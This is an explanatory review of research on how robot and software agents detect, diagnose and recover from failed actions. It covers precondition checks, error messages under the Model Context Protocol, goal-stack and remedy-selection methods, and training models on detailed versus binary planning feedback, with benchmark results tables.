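*VIKI-R* (2025) tests plans for teams of robots. It gives each model the same number of tries with and without feedback, to separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the model produced at least one valid plan.

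| Model | One try | Six tries, no feedback | Six tries, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.4 | 18.7 | 22.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.4 | 12.5 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.4 | 31.7 | 34.7 |

Five more tries without feedback gained almost nothing, presumably because the robot plans were near-copies of one another. GPT-4, by contrast, had solved many more Blocksworld problems when it simply tried again. Feedback added only two to four points, but that was more than repetition added. The comparison was between feedback and no feedback, so it doesn't show whether a bare "invalid" would have been enough to make the models vary their plans.

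### Preconditions written by a language model

CAPE needs a person to write the preconditions of every skill. *ConceptAgent* (Rivera, Byrd and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write them from each skill's name, its description and a list of available predicates. An ordinary program then checks the preconditions before the robot acts. If any are false, the program cancels the action and returns all the false ones to the planner, as VAL does in its repair advice.

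As a check, an expert wrote 42 preconditions for the same ten skills. The language model wrote 38, of which 37 matched the expert's. A missing precondition does limited harm, because the action fails without an explanation, as it would have done anyway. The one wrong precondition could do more harm by stopping the robot from doing something possible and giving it a false reason.

Rivera and colleagues tested the effect on 40 kitchen tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator, with Llama 3.1 70B as the planner. They also tried a tree search in which the model scores several possible sequences of actions before acting.

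| System | Moderate tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| With tree search | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| With precondition checks | 15% | 10% | 12.5% |
| With both | 35% | 15% | 25% |

The checks alone raised the number of completed tasks from two to five, which could easily be chance. With tree search, they raised it from two to ten, a gain of 20 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 4 to 36. The base agent had to infer why an action failed from its own past actions. When it couldn't search a cabinet, for example, it might not have realised that the cabinet was closed or too far away, or that its own hand was full. The comparison is therefore fairly close to a test of reporting only "failed" against naming the unmet precondition, although the checks also stop impossible actions before they start.

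*Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o instead of written preconditions. When an action fails, the model receives a description of the relevant objects and decides whether the step matters, whether something else has to happen first, and whether there is another way to reach the same result. If the task is still incomplete at the end of the plan, the model checks once more for what is missing. The agent completed 36.5% of household tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 24.9% without any recovery. Removing the question about missing preconditions lowered the score to 32.0%.

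### Rules that compare before and after

A precondition check can only explain why an action shouldn't start, so it can't detect a robot dropping a knife halfway through slicing a tomato. *Recover* (Cornelio and Diab, 2024) uses logical rules to infer such failures from the state before and after each action.

Their system stores facts about a simulated kitchen in an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. After every action, it records the objects it sees, their positions and condition, and any sound the action made. It then applies a rule for each type of failure. The rule for a dropped object has three parts:

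1. The robot was holding something before the action.
2. The action was not one that picks up or puts down an object.
3. The robot is holding nothing afterwards.

If all three are true, the system concludes that the robot dropped the object. The ontology also stores advice for each failure, and the advice may depend on the object. For example, if a ceramic cup falls and breaks, the robot should find another, but if a plastic cup falls, the robot can pick it up. GPT-4 receives this advice with the original plan, the goal and the current state, and writes the remaining steps.

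The rules detected every failure in 90 combinations of task and failure type. A language model that judged each step from the same kind of scene description identified the right step for only about half of the failures it was tested on. But Cornelio and Diab wrote the rules for this set of failures and gave the system correct labels for all the objects and sounds, so a complete set of rules should score 100%. The result doesn't show how well the rules would work with a real camera.

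Knowing what had gone wrong didn't guarantee a recovery. GPT-4 fixed the immediate problem about 70% of the time, and the robot then completed 59% of the easier tasks and 33% of the long ones. GPT-4 also kept writing plans for a robot with two arms, even when the prompt specified one. A planner without the diagnosis or the advice did much worse, recovering in 18% of the cases that the full system had fixed and 11% of those it had not. The first group favours the full system because it includes only that system's successes, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the advice because it removes both.

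### When the robot can't see the condition

Most of these systems worked with perfect knowledge of the scene. CAPE's simulated tests read the preconditions from VirtualHome's state, and Farag and colleagues took object information directly from their simulator. Raman and colleagues also assume every skill works whenever its preconditions hold. A real robot has to use images and other sensor data to determine whether is_open(fridge) is true, and it can't name a condition it doesn't perceive.

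In Farag and colleagues' tests, a list of logical preconditions would have caught few of the failures. The agent couldn't find the object in 41.1% of failures and was badly positioned in 32.2%. The three most common logical errors, such as trying to pick something up with a full hand, together made up 10.2%. For some of the failed actions, GPT-4o was asked whether a step was missing. Yet it proposed one for 93% of these actions, and only 14% of those then succeeded.

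The researchers looked at 30 actions that still failed after GPT-4o's extra steps. GPT-4o had missed the right precondition in only four of them. In 16, the agent couldn't find an object, and in the other ten, nothing in the scene description explained the failure. Those ten probably involved obstacles or awkward angles missing from the description. A better language model wouldn't have helped with them unless it also received better information about the space around the robot.

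ConceptAgent had a similar result in 30 trials on a real Spot robot, where an unmet symbolic precondition was never the main problem. The robot had to move one object to a new place in each trial, and it succeeded in six. Its plans were accurate and its navigation never failed, but it located the object in only 22 trials, and only six of its 13 attempts to put an object down worked. Clearing away clutter and awkward objects raised success from 10% to 40%.

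*CausGround* (2026), which also uses VirtualHome, gives the planner camera images and a list of its past actions marked "success" or "failure". The evaluation withholds the reason for each failure, although the simulator could supply it. This makes the test harder and closer to what a robot would face in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### How often robots misdiagnose failures

Newer systems often use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to explain a failure from a recording. Their accuracy varies widely. In *F4R* (2026), GPT-5.5 correctly identified both the stage at which a robot arm first failed and the cause in 69 of 80 recordings of tabletop tasks, and in five more on a second attempt. Of the remaining six, four involved a slight shift in the camera's viewpoint and two a change in lighting. These mistakes are understandable, since the model has to determine whether the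 objects moved or only the picture changed.

Smaller models did far worse on failures in chemistry laboratories. *LabRobFail* (2026) tested four open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2.5-8B. The models chose the right type of failure 31% to 42% of the time, but identified when it happened only 6% to 14% of the time. A planner that received these answers would often try to repair the wrong step. The gap between the two studies may come from the difficulty of the recordings as well as the strength of the models.

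Failures that leave an obvious trace are easier to catch. *Guardian* (2025) trained a vision-language model to detect failures. The model caught 96% of cases in which the robot made no progress and 86% in which the gripper didn't close. It caught only 61% of cases in which the robot handled the right object and finished the action but left the object in the wrong state or place. An example would be a fridge door that looks shut but is slightly ajar, which matters a lot when the planner has just marked the door as closed.

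Images of some failures may not show the cause. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), image classifiers levelled off at about 55% accuracy in identifying the causes of failed grasps. Part of that study forced a model to choose a cause even if it was uncertain. A robot that must always give a cause in its error messages is in the same position, and it might do better to report that it doesn't know.

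Published accuracy figures can also hide wrong diagnoses. According to *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026), many studies score an explanation by how closely its text resembles a reference answer. "The fridge door is open" and "the fridge door is not open" share nearly all their words but call for different repairs. F4R is much stricter, requiring both the stage and the cause to match a human label. The two-handed tasks in *Which Hand Was Late?* add another difficulty because the fault may be in the timing between the arms. The paper's researchers know of no earlier benchmark that includes this kind of failure.

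A sensor or a checking program may also report a failure that never happened. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) warns that an agent has to rule this out before it rewrites the program that controls a robot. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra revised such a program five times. Every version of the feedback included whether the run succeeded and why it ended. Some versions added the exact positions of objects, or video and a record of the robot's joints. The richer feedback improved success by amounts that varied by task, but a robot outside the laboratory wouldn't have the exact positions.

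### Acting to find the cause

A robot can sometimes settle an uncertain diagnosis with an experiment. Thierauf and Scheutz's *Self-Debugging Robots* demonstrates this with a wheeled robot whose head camera is covered. The robot perceives obstacles in every direction and stops. A behaviour-tree planner here would find that the condition "the path is clear" had failed, and would try to move an obstacle that doesn't exist.

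Thierauf and Scheutz give the robot a graph that links its possible faults to the parts they affect and to observations that would reveal them. The robot picks a test that divides the remaining suspects as evenly as possible. In the demonstration, it goes through these steps:

1. It holds its gripper in front of the camera and can't see it, so either the camera or the arm is at fault.
2. It holds the gripper in front of its laser scanner, which detects it, so the arm works.
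3. The camera must be either broken or covered. No available test can distinguish the two, so the robot tries the only one it can fix and sweeps its arm across the camera.
4. The obstruction falls away, and the robot continues to its destination.

In another run, the researchers pressed the emergency stop. Every test then failed because the robot couldn't move, and the robot called for a human. A person must still list the possible faults in advance and provide the actions that fix them. The researchers show that the method works in four scenarios but don't measure how often it finds the wrong cause.

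## Agents that use software tools: error messages and the model's own diagnoses

Agents that work through software rarely have to diagnose a blocked camera. When a payment app refuses a request, it usually returns an error, but programmers write most of these errors for other programmers. The app may reply "401", the standard web code for a request without valid credentials, without saying that the agent should have logged in. The language model then has to find the unmet precondition itself, whereas VAL did this for GPT-4 in Blocksworld.

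### Errors that reach the model

The model can only do this if it sees the error. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting language models to other programs. A server provides the tools, and a client in the application running the model sends the model's calls to the server and brings back the results. The current rules on errors are in *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026. This still seems to be the latest version, since *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) describes plans for the next one in November.

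The specification divides errors into two kinds. A protocol error usually means the request was wrong. For example, it may have named a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error means the tool received the request but couldn't carry it out. Clients should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself. They may also pass on protocol errors, but the model is less likely to be able to fix those.

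The Model Context Protocol used to leave it unclear whether invalid arguments were protocol errors or tool execution errors. The proposal that settled the question, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, describes a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates. The tool's schema, the formal description of its inputs, can require a correctly formatted date but not a future one. If the server reported a past date as a protocol error, the model didn't receive the reason for the failure. According to the proposal, the code editor Cursor would typically send a date in 2024 and repeat the same call three times.

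The current Model Context Protocol specification treats a departure date in the past as an execution error. Its sample message is "Invalid departure date: must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025." From this message, the model learns which precondition was unmet and that it needs to choose a future date. An earlier version, Model Context Protocol (2025), already had this rule. The current version also advises reporting an expired shopping basket in the error so that the model can create a new one.

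The Model Context Protocol's official guide for TypeScript developers, *Errors*, recommends including a recovery hint in error messages. In its example, a request for a note called "drafts" fails, and the reply lists the notes that do exist. A similar list of alternatives accounted for nearly all the benefit in the VeriHarness experiment.

MCP doesn't guarantee a diagnosis, however, because "should" is only a recommendation. A server could apparently return only the word "failed" as an execution error without breaking a rule. The proposal predicts that models will complete more tasks if they receive input errors, but it gives no measurements.

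### A stack of goals

*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents VBL, a method built on top of ReAct for agents that receive an error without a diagnosis. The same model acts, checks its goals and diagnoses its failures, so nobody has to write a list of preconditions.

VBL keeps the agent's goals in a stack, a list in which only the top item is active. The bottom item is always the user's task. In the apple task, the stack might contain "bring the apple to the table" with "take the apple from the fridge" above it. Three operations change the stack:

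- A push puts a missing prerequisite on top. If the fridge is shut, "open the fridge" becomes the active goal.
- A pop removes a goal once the agent has achieved it. With the door open, the agent returns to taking the apple.
- A backtrack abandons the active goal and returns to the one below. If the fridge turns out to be empty, the agent goes back to the whole task and looks for another way to do it.

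Backtracking changes only the plan. The fridge door stays open, and money that the agent has already sent stays sent.

The model runs a readiness check when a goal becomes active, after a failure, and after an important change in the environment. The check assesses whether the goal still serves the user's task and whether the agent can pursue it now.

| Result of the readiness check | Change to the stack |
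|---|---|
| The agent has already achieved the goal | Pop |
| The goal doesn't serve the task | Backtrack |
| The goal serves the task, but a prerequisite is missing | Push the prerequisite |
| The agent can go ahead, or the model is unsure | None |

The system accepts a prerequisite only if it is concrete ("open fridge 1" rather than "explore") and the model hasn't already proposed it for the same goal.

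If the agent fails twice in a row on the same goal, the model makes a separate diagnosis. It has to choose one of four types of failure, and each type triggers one response.

| Type of failure | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | The goal needs something that is absent | Push the missing condition as a new goal |
| Wrong decomposition | The agent has divided the task up badly | Backtrack |
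| Transient | The failure is temporary | Keep the stack and retry, up to eight times per goal |
| Unrecoverable | This path can't make progress | Mark the path as failed and backtrack |

In the paper's full procedure, "wrong decomposition" and "unrecoverable" lead to the same instructions, so confusing the two has no effect on the stack. Mistaking a missing precondition for a temporary failure would matter more, because the agent could use up its steps repeating an action that can't work.

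No type covers a call with badly formed arguments, the error that MCP's rule is about. In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to request $13 from a friend named Stacy and twice searched for her with the wrong parameters. The model diagnosed this as a wrong decomposition. The system backtracked to the original request, and the agent then completed it. The label described the fault poorly, but backtracking got the agent out of the search where it was stuck.

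### A payment that needs a login

Liu and colleagues give a fuller example from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. The agent has to settle a shared dinner through the payment app Venmo by requesting the taxi fare from the roommates and paying Nancy for the food.

| Stack, bottom to top | What happens |
|---|---|
| Settle the dinner | The agent searches the phone's contacts for Nancy. The phone app returns a 401 error because the call has no access token. |
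| Settle the dinner | The readiness check finds that the goal still serves the task but needs a login, and the system pushes that step. |
| Settle the dinner; log in | The agent logs in to the phone app and Venmo and receives the tokens. The system pops the login goal. |
| Settle the dinner | The agent sends the requests and pays Nancy. |

The agent passed all ten of the task's tests. The four types of failure did not contribute to this result, because the readiness check found the missing login after one error and the diagnosis requires two errors.

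ReAct received 401 errors on the same task and passed one of the ten tests. It switched between sending requests without a token, trying to log in with wrongly formatted arguments, and searching the documentation until it ran out of steps. It seems to have at least partly identified what was missing, since it tried to log in. VBL may have helped mainly by making the login a goal that the agent had to finish before returning to the payment.

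The paper's AppWorld prompts also gave the readiness check a hint, since the check on the whole task tests only for a missing login. The model had to recognise just one known precondition, which is much easier than picking the right one out of many. ReAct's prompt also covered access tokens and included an example with a login, but nothing made the model check for a login after an error.

### Success rates and costs

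Liu and colleagues tested VBL with three models on 168 normal and 417 harder AppWorld tasks, 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, and 211 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, including in runs without the readiness check or without the diagnosis.

| Model and method | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, harder | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
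|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ReAct | 17.3 | 8.6 | 81.3 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, VBL | 35.7 | 30.7 | 87.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no readiness check | 35.1 | 28.1 | 76.1 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no diagnosis | 34.5 | 28.5 | 79.9 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 48.8 | 30.2 | 85.1 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o, VBL | 50.0 | 31.7 | 94.8 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o, no readiness check | 44.0 | 29.5 | 93.3 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o, no diagnosis | 39.3 | 26.6 | 82.8 | 48.3 |
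| DeepSeek-V3.2, ReAct | 60.1 | 56.1 | 84.3 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, VBL | 66.1 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no readiness check | 61.9 | 52.5 | 87.3 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no diagnosis | 64.9 | 51.6 | 81.3 | 69.2 |

VBL beat ReAct in all 12 comparisons, but the size of the gain varied widely. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the small Qwen model completed 36 tasks with ReAct and 128 with VBL. GPT-4o completed only six more of the harder tasks with VBL and two more of the normal ones, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

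On ALFWorld, a simpler method called ReflAct did nearly as well as VBL with two of the models, completing one fewer task with Qwen and two fewer with GPT-4o. Before each action, ReflAct has the model write a sentence comparing the current state with the goal.

The extra checks use extra tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The paper gives the cost only for Qwen.

| Tasks | ReAct, thousand tokens per task | VBL, thousand tokens per task | ReAct, per completed task | VBL, per completed task |
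|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | 138.9 | 221.5 | 804.8 | 620.2 |
| AppWorld, harder | 223.3 | 448.5 | 2,587.5 | 1,460.9 |
| ALFWorld | 63.1 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 66.6 | 162.5 | 200.7 | 342.9 |

VBL used fewer tokens per completed task on AppWorld, about the same number on ALFWorld and 71% more on ScienceWorld. With GPT-4o, VBL completed so few additional AppWorld tasks that almost any increase in total tokens would have raised the number used per completed task.

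The researchers didn't let ReAct spend the same number of tokens on further attempts. A rough calculation shows how much that might matter. On the harder AppWorld tasks, two ReAct attempts would use about as many tokens as one VBL run. If each attempt had the same chance of success and something could pick out the successful one, Qwen would complete

1 − (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 16.5%

of the tasks, well below VBL's 30.7%. On ScienceWorld, the same calculation gives about 55%, which is above VBL's 47.4%. Extra tokens therefore can't explain the AppWorld gain but might explain the one on ScienceWorld.

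### Did the diagnosis help?

Removing the diagnosis lowered the score in all 12 cases, by between 1.2 and 13.4 points. In seven of them, the agent then did worse than plain ReAct, so a goal stack can evidently do harm. If the readiness check wrongly clears the agent to go ahead, the agent may keep working on the same impossible goal.

These runs don't isolate the effect of the four labels, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, because removing the diagnosis also removed the limit on retries and the backtracking after repeated failure. A system that always backtracked after two failures, without naming a cause, might have recovered most of the loss, but the researchers leave that test to future work. They also don't report how often the model's diagnoses were correct. This matters because GPT-4 was very bad at explaining faults in its own Blocksworld plans, although it had no error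 message to work from there.

VBL helped most with Qwen on AppWorld, but the diagnosis mattered least there. The agent kept most of its gain when either the diagnosis or the readiness check was removed. Many AppWorld tasks require a login, and perhaps either component alone is enough to detect that it is missing.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether naming types of error helps. Six open models wrote complete plans for using tools, then revised them after a critique. Some critiques used a list of six error types, such as breaking a constraint or misunderstanding what a tool does. When a separate critic used the list, the share of correct plans rose by 25 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Without the list, every model gained less, with increases of 3 to 27 points. When the models chose only the next few actions, the list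 made little difference.

The grading may explain part of the gain for complete plans. Another language model graded the plans by looking for the same six types of error, so the list may have given the planners the grader's criteria. Sun and colleagues also ran some revised plans in two simulated environments, where the revised plans did slightly better than the originals. That test compared a critique with no critique, so it doesn't show what the list of error types added.

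### DARC: choosing remedies from past failures

VBL diagnoses each failure as it happens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, instead make one diagnosis for a whole family of tasks before the agent starts work. Their system, DARC, goes through these steps:

1. It runs the agent on practice tasks and finds the most common kind of failure.
2. It rules out remedies that can't fix that kind of failure.
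3. It tries each remaining remedy on training tasks and records how often the remedy works and what it costs.
4. It picks a short sequence of remedies and keeps that sequence fixed from then on.

The best sequence is the one with the highest value of

success rate − λ · max(0, average cost − free allowance)

where λ sets how heavily extra cost counts. Cost can mean steps in the environment or the number of examples in the prompt. When the agent works on a new task, DARC tries the remedies in order and stops when one succeeds.

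The researchers used three sets of tasks. In ALFWorld, the main problem was impossible actions, so DARC ranked the possible ones and showed the agent the top 12. In AppWorld, the agent often didn't know the right procedure, so DARC supplied instructions for the apps. On two tasks involving financial reports, answers tended to be in the wrong format, so DARC added solved examples to the prompt.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed or questions answered correctly. ACE is a competing method that builds up a general playbook of advice.

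| Model and method | ALFWorld, new rooms | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, harder | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 39.6 | 23.2 | 13.4 | 38.0 |
| With ACE | 54.5 | 54.8 | 35.7 | 80.5 |
| With DARC | 90.3 | 95.8 | 54.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B alone | 55.2 | 42.3 | 23.7 | 35.8 |
| With ACE | 81.3 | 79.2 | 74.6 | 80.5 |
| With DARC | 95.5 | 93.5 | 65.5 | 93.0 |

DARC usually did best, although ACE beat it on the harder AppWorld tasks with Qwen3.5-27B and also with a third model, Qwen3.6-27B.

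The AppWorld comparison may favour DARC. DARC tries a later remedy only after the benchmark's own verifier reports that an earlier one failed, so it can get several attempts and learn whether each one worked. If the other methods had only one attempt, part of DARC's lead comes from retrying. Retrying helped GPT-4 a great deal in Blocksworld, even without feedback.

On the financial tasks, choosing the right kind of remedy mattered much more than adjusting its details. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adding one solved example to every prompt gave 93.0%, compared with 94.5% when DARC chose the number of examples. A remedy for a different kind of failure gave 37.8%, about the same as no remedy.

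The most useful test of diagnosis is on ALFWorld, where the researchers gave the agent different parts of DARC's help on the same 134 tasks.

| What the agent received | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| All possible actions | 39.6 |
| The same, plus DARC's diagnosis as a label | 38.8 |
| The same actions, plus the type of task and the relevant objects | 43.3 |
| The 12 best-ranked actions and recovery instructions | 90.3 |

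The label alone did not help. It identified only a general kind of failure and was the same for every task, so an agent in front of a closed fridge still had to work out that the door was shut. The result doesn't conflict with the Blocksworld experiment, in which the message identified a condition that was false at that moment.

A full list of possible actions wasn't enough either, though it often was in VeriHarness. ALFWorld tasks take many more steps, and most of the possible actions make no progress. DARC ranks the actions using rules based on the goal, the stage of the task and what worked in training. The ranking alone added about 4 points and the instructions alone added nothing, but together they added about 49. A program that always took the top-ranked action completed only 40.3% of the tasks, so the language model's choice among the 12 was important.

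The starting score in these tests was low. In the VBL experiment, which used the same number of ALFWorld tasks, plain ReAct completed 84.3% of them with an older DeepSeek model. A better basic agent would have left much less for DARC to improve.

### When a clear error isn't enough

An error message can be clear without showing the agent what to do next. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested what agents do when a tool they need stops working. They turned an existing set of database questions into 830 problems and 4,450 functions. The functions have uninformative names, and the agent has to find the right ones with a search tool. Every problem has at least two solutions that share no functions.

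When the agent calls its first correct function, the benchmark disables that function. In one problem, the agent has to find the employees who report to Shelley, and their salaries. It calls a function that would answer the question directly and receives the error "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function." It can still succeed by looking up Shelley's employee number with one function and passing it to another. Qwen2.5 found this route after two more searches, but agents often didn't.

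| Model | Correct, all functions working (%) | Correct, first function disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1 | 35.3 |

Accuracy fell by 19 to 30 points. The agents mainly struggled to find another function. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the search results, and in another 12% to 26% it appeared but the agent never used it. When the researchers removed the search tool and gave Qwen2.5 only the three functions relevant to the problem, disabling one of them made little difference. When they added 81 irrelevant functions, its accuracy fell below 40%.

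Unlike the other errors in this section, this one involves a missing condition that the agent can't meet. The agent can't repair function_987 the way it can log in after a 401. The message rules out one plan, but the agent still has to find another among thousands of functions. A message that also named a working alternative would probably have helped a lot.

The drop in accuracy may exaggerate how badly the agents responded to the error. When everything works, an agent can use whichever solution it finds first, but the solution that remains after the error may be harder to find. Removing the function before the agent started would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such test. Every agent also received the same clear error message, so the benchmark doesn't compare that message with a bare failure signal.

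Newer models seem better at changing their approach after a tool fails. Sun and colleagues created 300 cases in which a tool returned an error and a suitable substitute was available, then recorded the model's next action.

| Model | Used the substitute (%) | Used another tool (%) | Retried the broken tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0 | 18.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
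| GPT-5 | 76.3 | 17.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 28.3 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 46.3 | 6.3 |

The best models switched to the substitute nearly twice as often as GPT-4o. This test is easier than *Hell or High Water* because the substitute is already among the tools the model can see. The test also stops after one action, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have finished the task. The three leading models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

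Sometimes the agent has no way left to do the task and should report that it can't. When Wang and colleagues left only irrelevant functions, Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen2.5 usually kept trying until it ran out of turns. Newer models also vary. When Sun and colleagues removed a tool that the task required, GPT-5 declined 75% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 16%.

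## Training a model on explanations of failure or on a score

The agents in the previous section used error messages to recover during a task. A model can also learn from its failures during training, so that it later makes fewer errors without feedback. A counting example shows why it might learn faster from an explanation than from a score.

### Three preconditions among twenty facts

Suppose an action has three preconditions, and the agent knows only that they are among 20 facts about the room. The number of possible sets is

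(20 · 19 · 18) / (3 · 2 · 1) = 1,140

The agent makes some of the facts true, tries the action and sees whether it works. Each trial has two possible results, so ten trials can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets. The agent therefore needs at least 11 trials in the worst case.

Now suppose that each failure message includes one unmet precondition. The agent starts with all 20 facts false, and the first message lists is_open(fridge). The agent opens the fridge, tries again and learns the second precondition, then the third, so three failures are enough to find all three. If the message lists every unmet precondition, as VAL's repair advice does, one failure is enough.

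An agent with only success-or-failure results can come close to the minimum of 11 trials if it chooses them well. It could list the facts in order, make the first few true and the rest false, and use binary search to find the shortest run of true facts that works. The last fact in that run is a precondition. The agent keeps it true and searches for the other two in the same way, which takes at most 15 trials in all. An agent that tries three facts at a time might go through more than a thousand sets. The diagnosis therefore saves about a dozen trials for an agent that searches efficiently, and far more for one that doesn't.

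The example assumes that the preconditions never change, that the reports are accurate, and that the agent can see every fact and set each one separately. These assumptions don't hold in real tasks. For example, hand_empty and holding(apple) can't both be true, and a robot may not be able to tell whether the door is open.

### When language feedback provably helps

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, prove a more general version of this result. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives written feedback. The action also earns a reward, which the agent never sees. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which describes the problem fully enough to determine both the rewards and the feedback. The proof needs the true hypothesis to be in the set, and it makes three further assumptions:

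1. The agent can work out the reward of any action under a given hypothesis.
2. It has a test that gives a hypothesis a penalty of zero if the feedback is consistent with it and a positive penalty otherwise.
3. The feedback is unbiased, meaning that no false hypothesis has a lower average penalty than the true one.

The third assumption allows some wrong messages, as long as they don't systematically favour a false hypothesis.

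Xu and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by its "transfer eluder dimension". Roughly, this is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after the feedback on all the earlier ones. They calculate it for an agent that must find a hidden solution of L steps, with S options for each step. The last column gives the result for five steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

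| Feedback | Difficulty grows as | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | Sᴸ | 100,000 |
| The position of the first wrong step | S · L | 50 |
| The correct version of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 |

Most of the saving comes from knowing where the first error is, because the agent can then solve one step at a time. Xu and colleagues call this feedback an explanation, but it corresponds to "step 2 failed" in the fridge example. The table has no row for an unmet precondition, which would probably fall between the second and third rows because it rules out many repairs but doesn't always determine the right one.

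These exponential savings apply to particular problems. The general guarantee is only that, by this measure, learning from the feedback is no harder than learning from the reward if the feedback can distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards.

The paper also gives an algorithm, HELiX, which discards hypotheses that don't fit the feedback. If the remaining ones agree on a best action, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis. Over T attempts, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action is at most about

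T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d

where N is the number of meaningfully different hypotheses and d is the transfer eluder dimension. Since T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero.

In this model, every attempt starts from the same situation, so it fits a plan-and-check loop better than it fits a robot. A language model may also fail to meet the assumptions, as GPT-4 probably did in Mystery Blocksworld. Xu and colleagues tested HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, where it earned more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting. But both methods received language feedback, so the experiment doesn't compare language feedback with a score.

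### PDDL-Instruct: feedback in training, none at test

Verma and colleagues made a more direct comparison in PDDL-Instruct, which uses VAL's feedback to train a model to plan. The training has two phases.

In the first phase, the model reads a domain's rules, a problem and a plan, and learns to explain why each action can or can't run. In one sample, the plan begins by stacking block a on block b while the robot's hand is empty. The model should answer that the action can't run because holding(a) is false.

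In the second phase, the model writes its own plans, including the state before and after each action. VAL checks them and gives either binary or detailed feedback, and the model uses it to improve. This continues for 10 or 15 rounds. In each round, training first improves the individual steps and then the whole plans. For each step, it tries to reduce

(number of wrong facts in the predicted state) + 0.1 · penalty

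The penalty is 1 for an unmet precondition or a wrong effect and 1.5 for a missed goal. For example, if the model takes the apple but leaves hand_empty in the next state, that state has one wrong fact. Training still turns part of the diagnosis into a number, but the number applies to one step instead of the whole plan.

At test time, the model gets no feedback, and VAL only counts the valid plans. The table shows how many of 100 problems each model solved.

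| Model and domain | Untrained | Phase 1 only | Binary, 10 rounds | Detailed, 10 rounds | Binary, 15 rounds | Detailed, 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Blocksworld | 28 | 78 | 84 | 91 | 89 | 94 |
| Llama-3, Mystery Blocksworld | 1 | 32 | 47 | 59 | 49 | 64 |
| Llama-3, Logistics | 11 | 23 | 61 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 35 | 41 | 79 | 87 | 84 | 91 |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 3 | 17 | 39 | 54 | 44 | 59 |
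| GPT-4, Logistics | 6 | 27 | 64 | 72 | 69 | 78 |

At 15 rounds, detailed feedback added 5, 15 and 7 points for Llama-3 and 7, 15 and 9 for GPT-4. Each test had 100 problems, so most of these gaps, taken individually, could be due to chance. The 15-point gaps have a 95% interval of about 1 to 29 points. But detailed feedback did better in all 12 comparisons, so it probably helped.

The paper also reports that extra rounds added an average of 4.3 points with detailed feedback and 3.3 with binary feedback. In its own table, however, the averages are 4.5 for detailed feedback and 5.5 for binary. Nearly all of that difference comes from Llama-3 on Logistics, which gained 11 points with binary feedback. Without that one result, the averages are 4.6 for detailed feedback and 4.4 for binary, so the data don't show that either kind of feedback makes extra rounds more useful.

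Both versions began with the first phase, which had already taught the model to explain failures, and even the "binary" feedback names the failed action. The gap between the two versions therefore measures only what the repair advice and written explanation add, not how explanations compare with a bare score. On Logistics, practising with VAL mattered much more than the extra detail. Llama-3 rose from 23 to 72 with binary feedback, and detailed feedback added seven more points.

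Detailed feedback helped most in Mystery Blocksworld, where naming the unmet precondition hadn't helped GPT-4 without training. This may be because training gives a model time to learn what the disguised words mean.

The results for Llama-3 are easier to interpret than those for GPT-4. GPT-4's weights weren't public when the paper appeared, and it is unclear how the researchers applied their training method to it.

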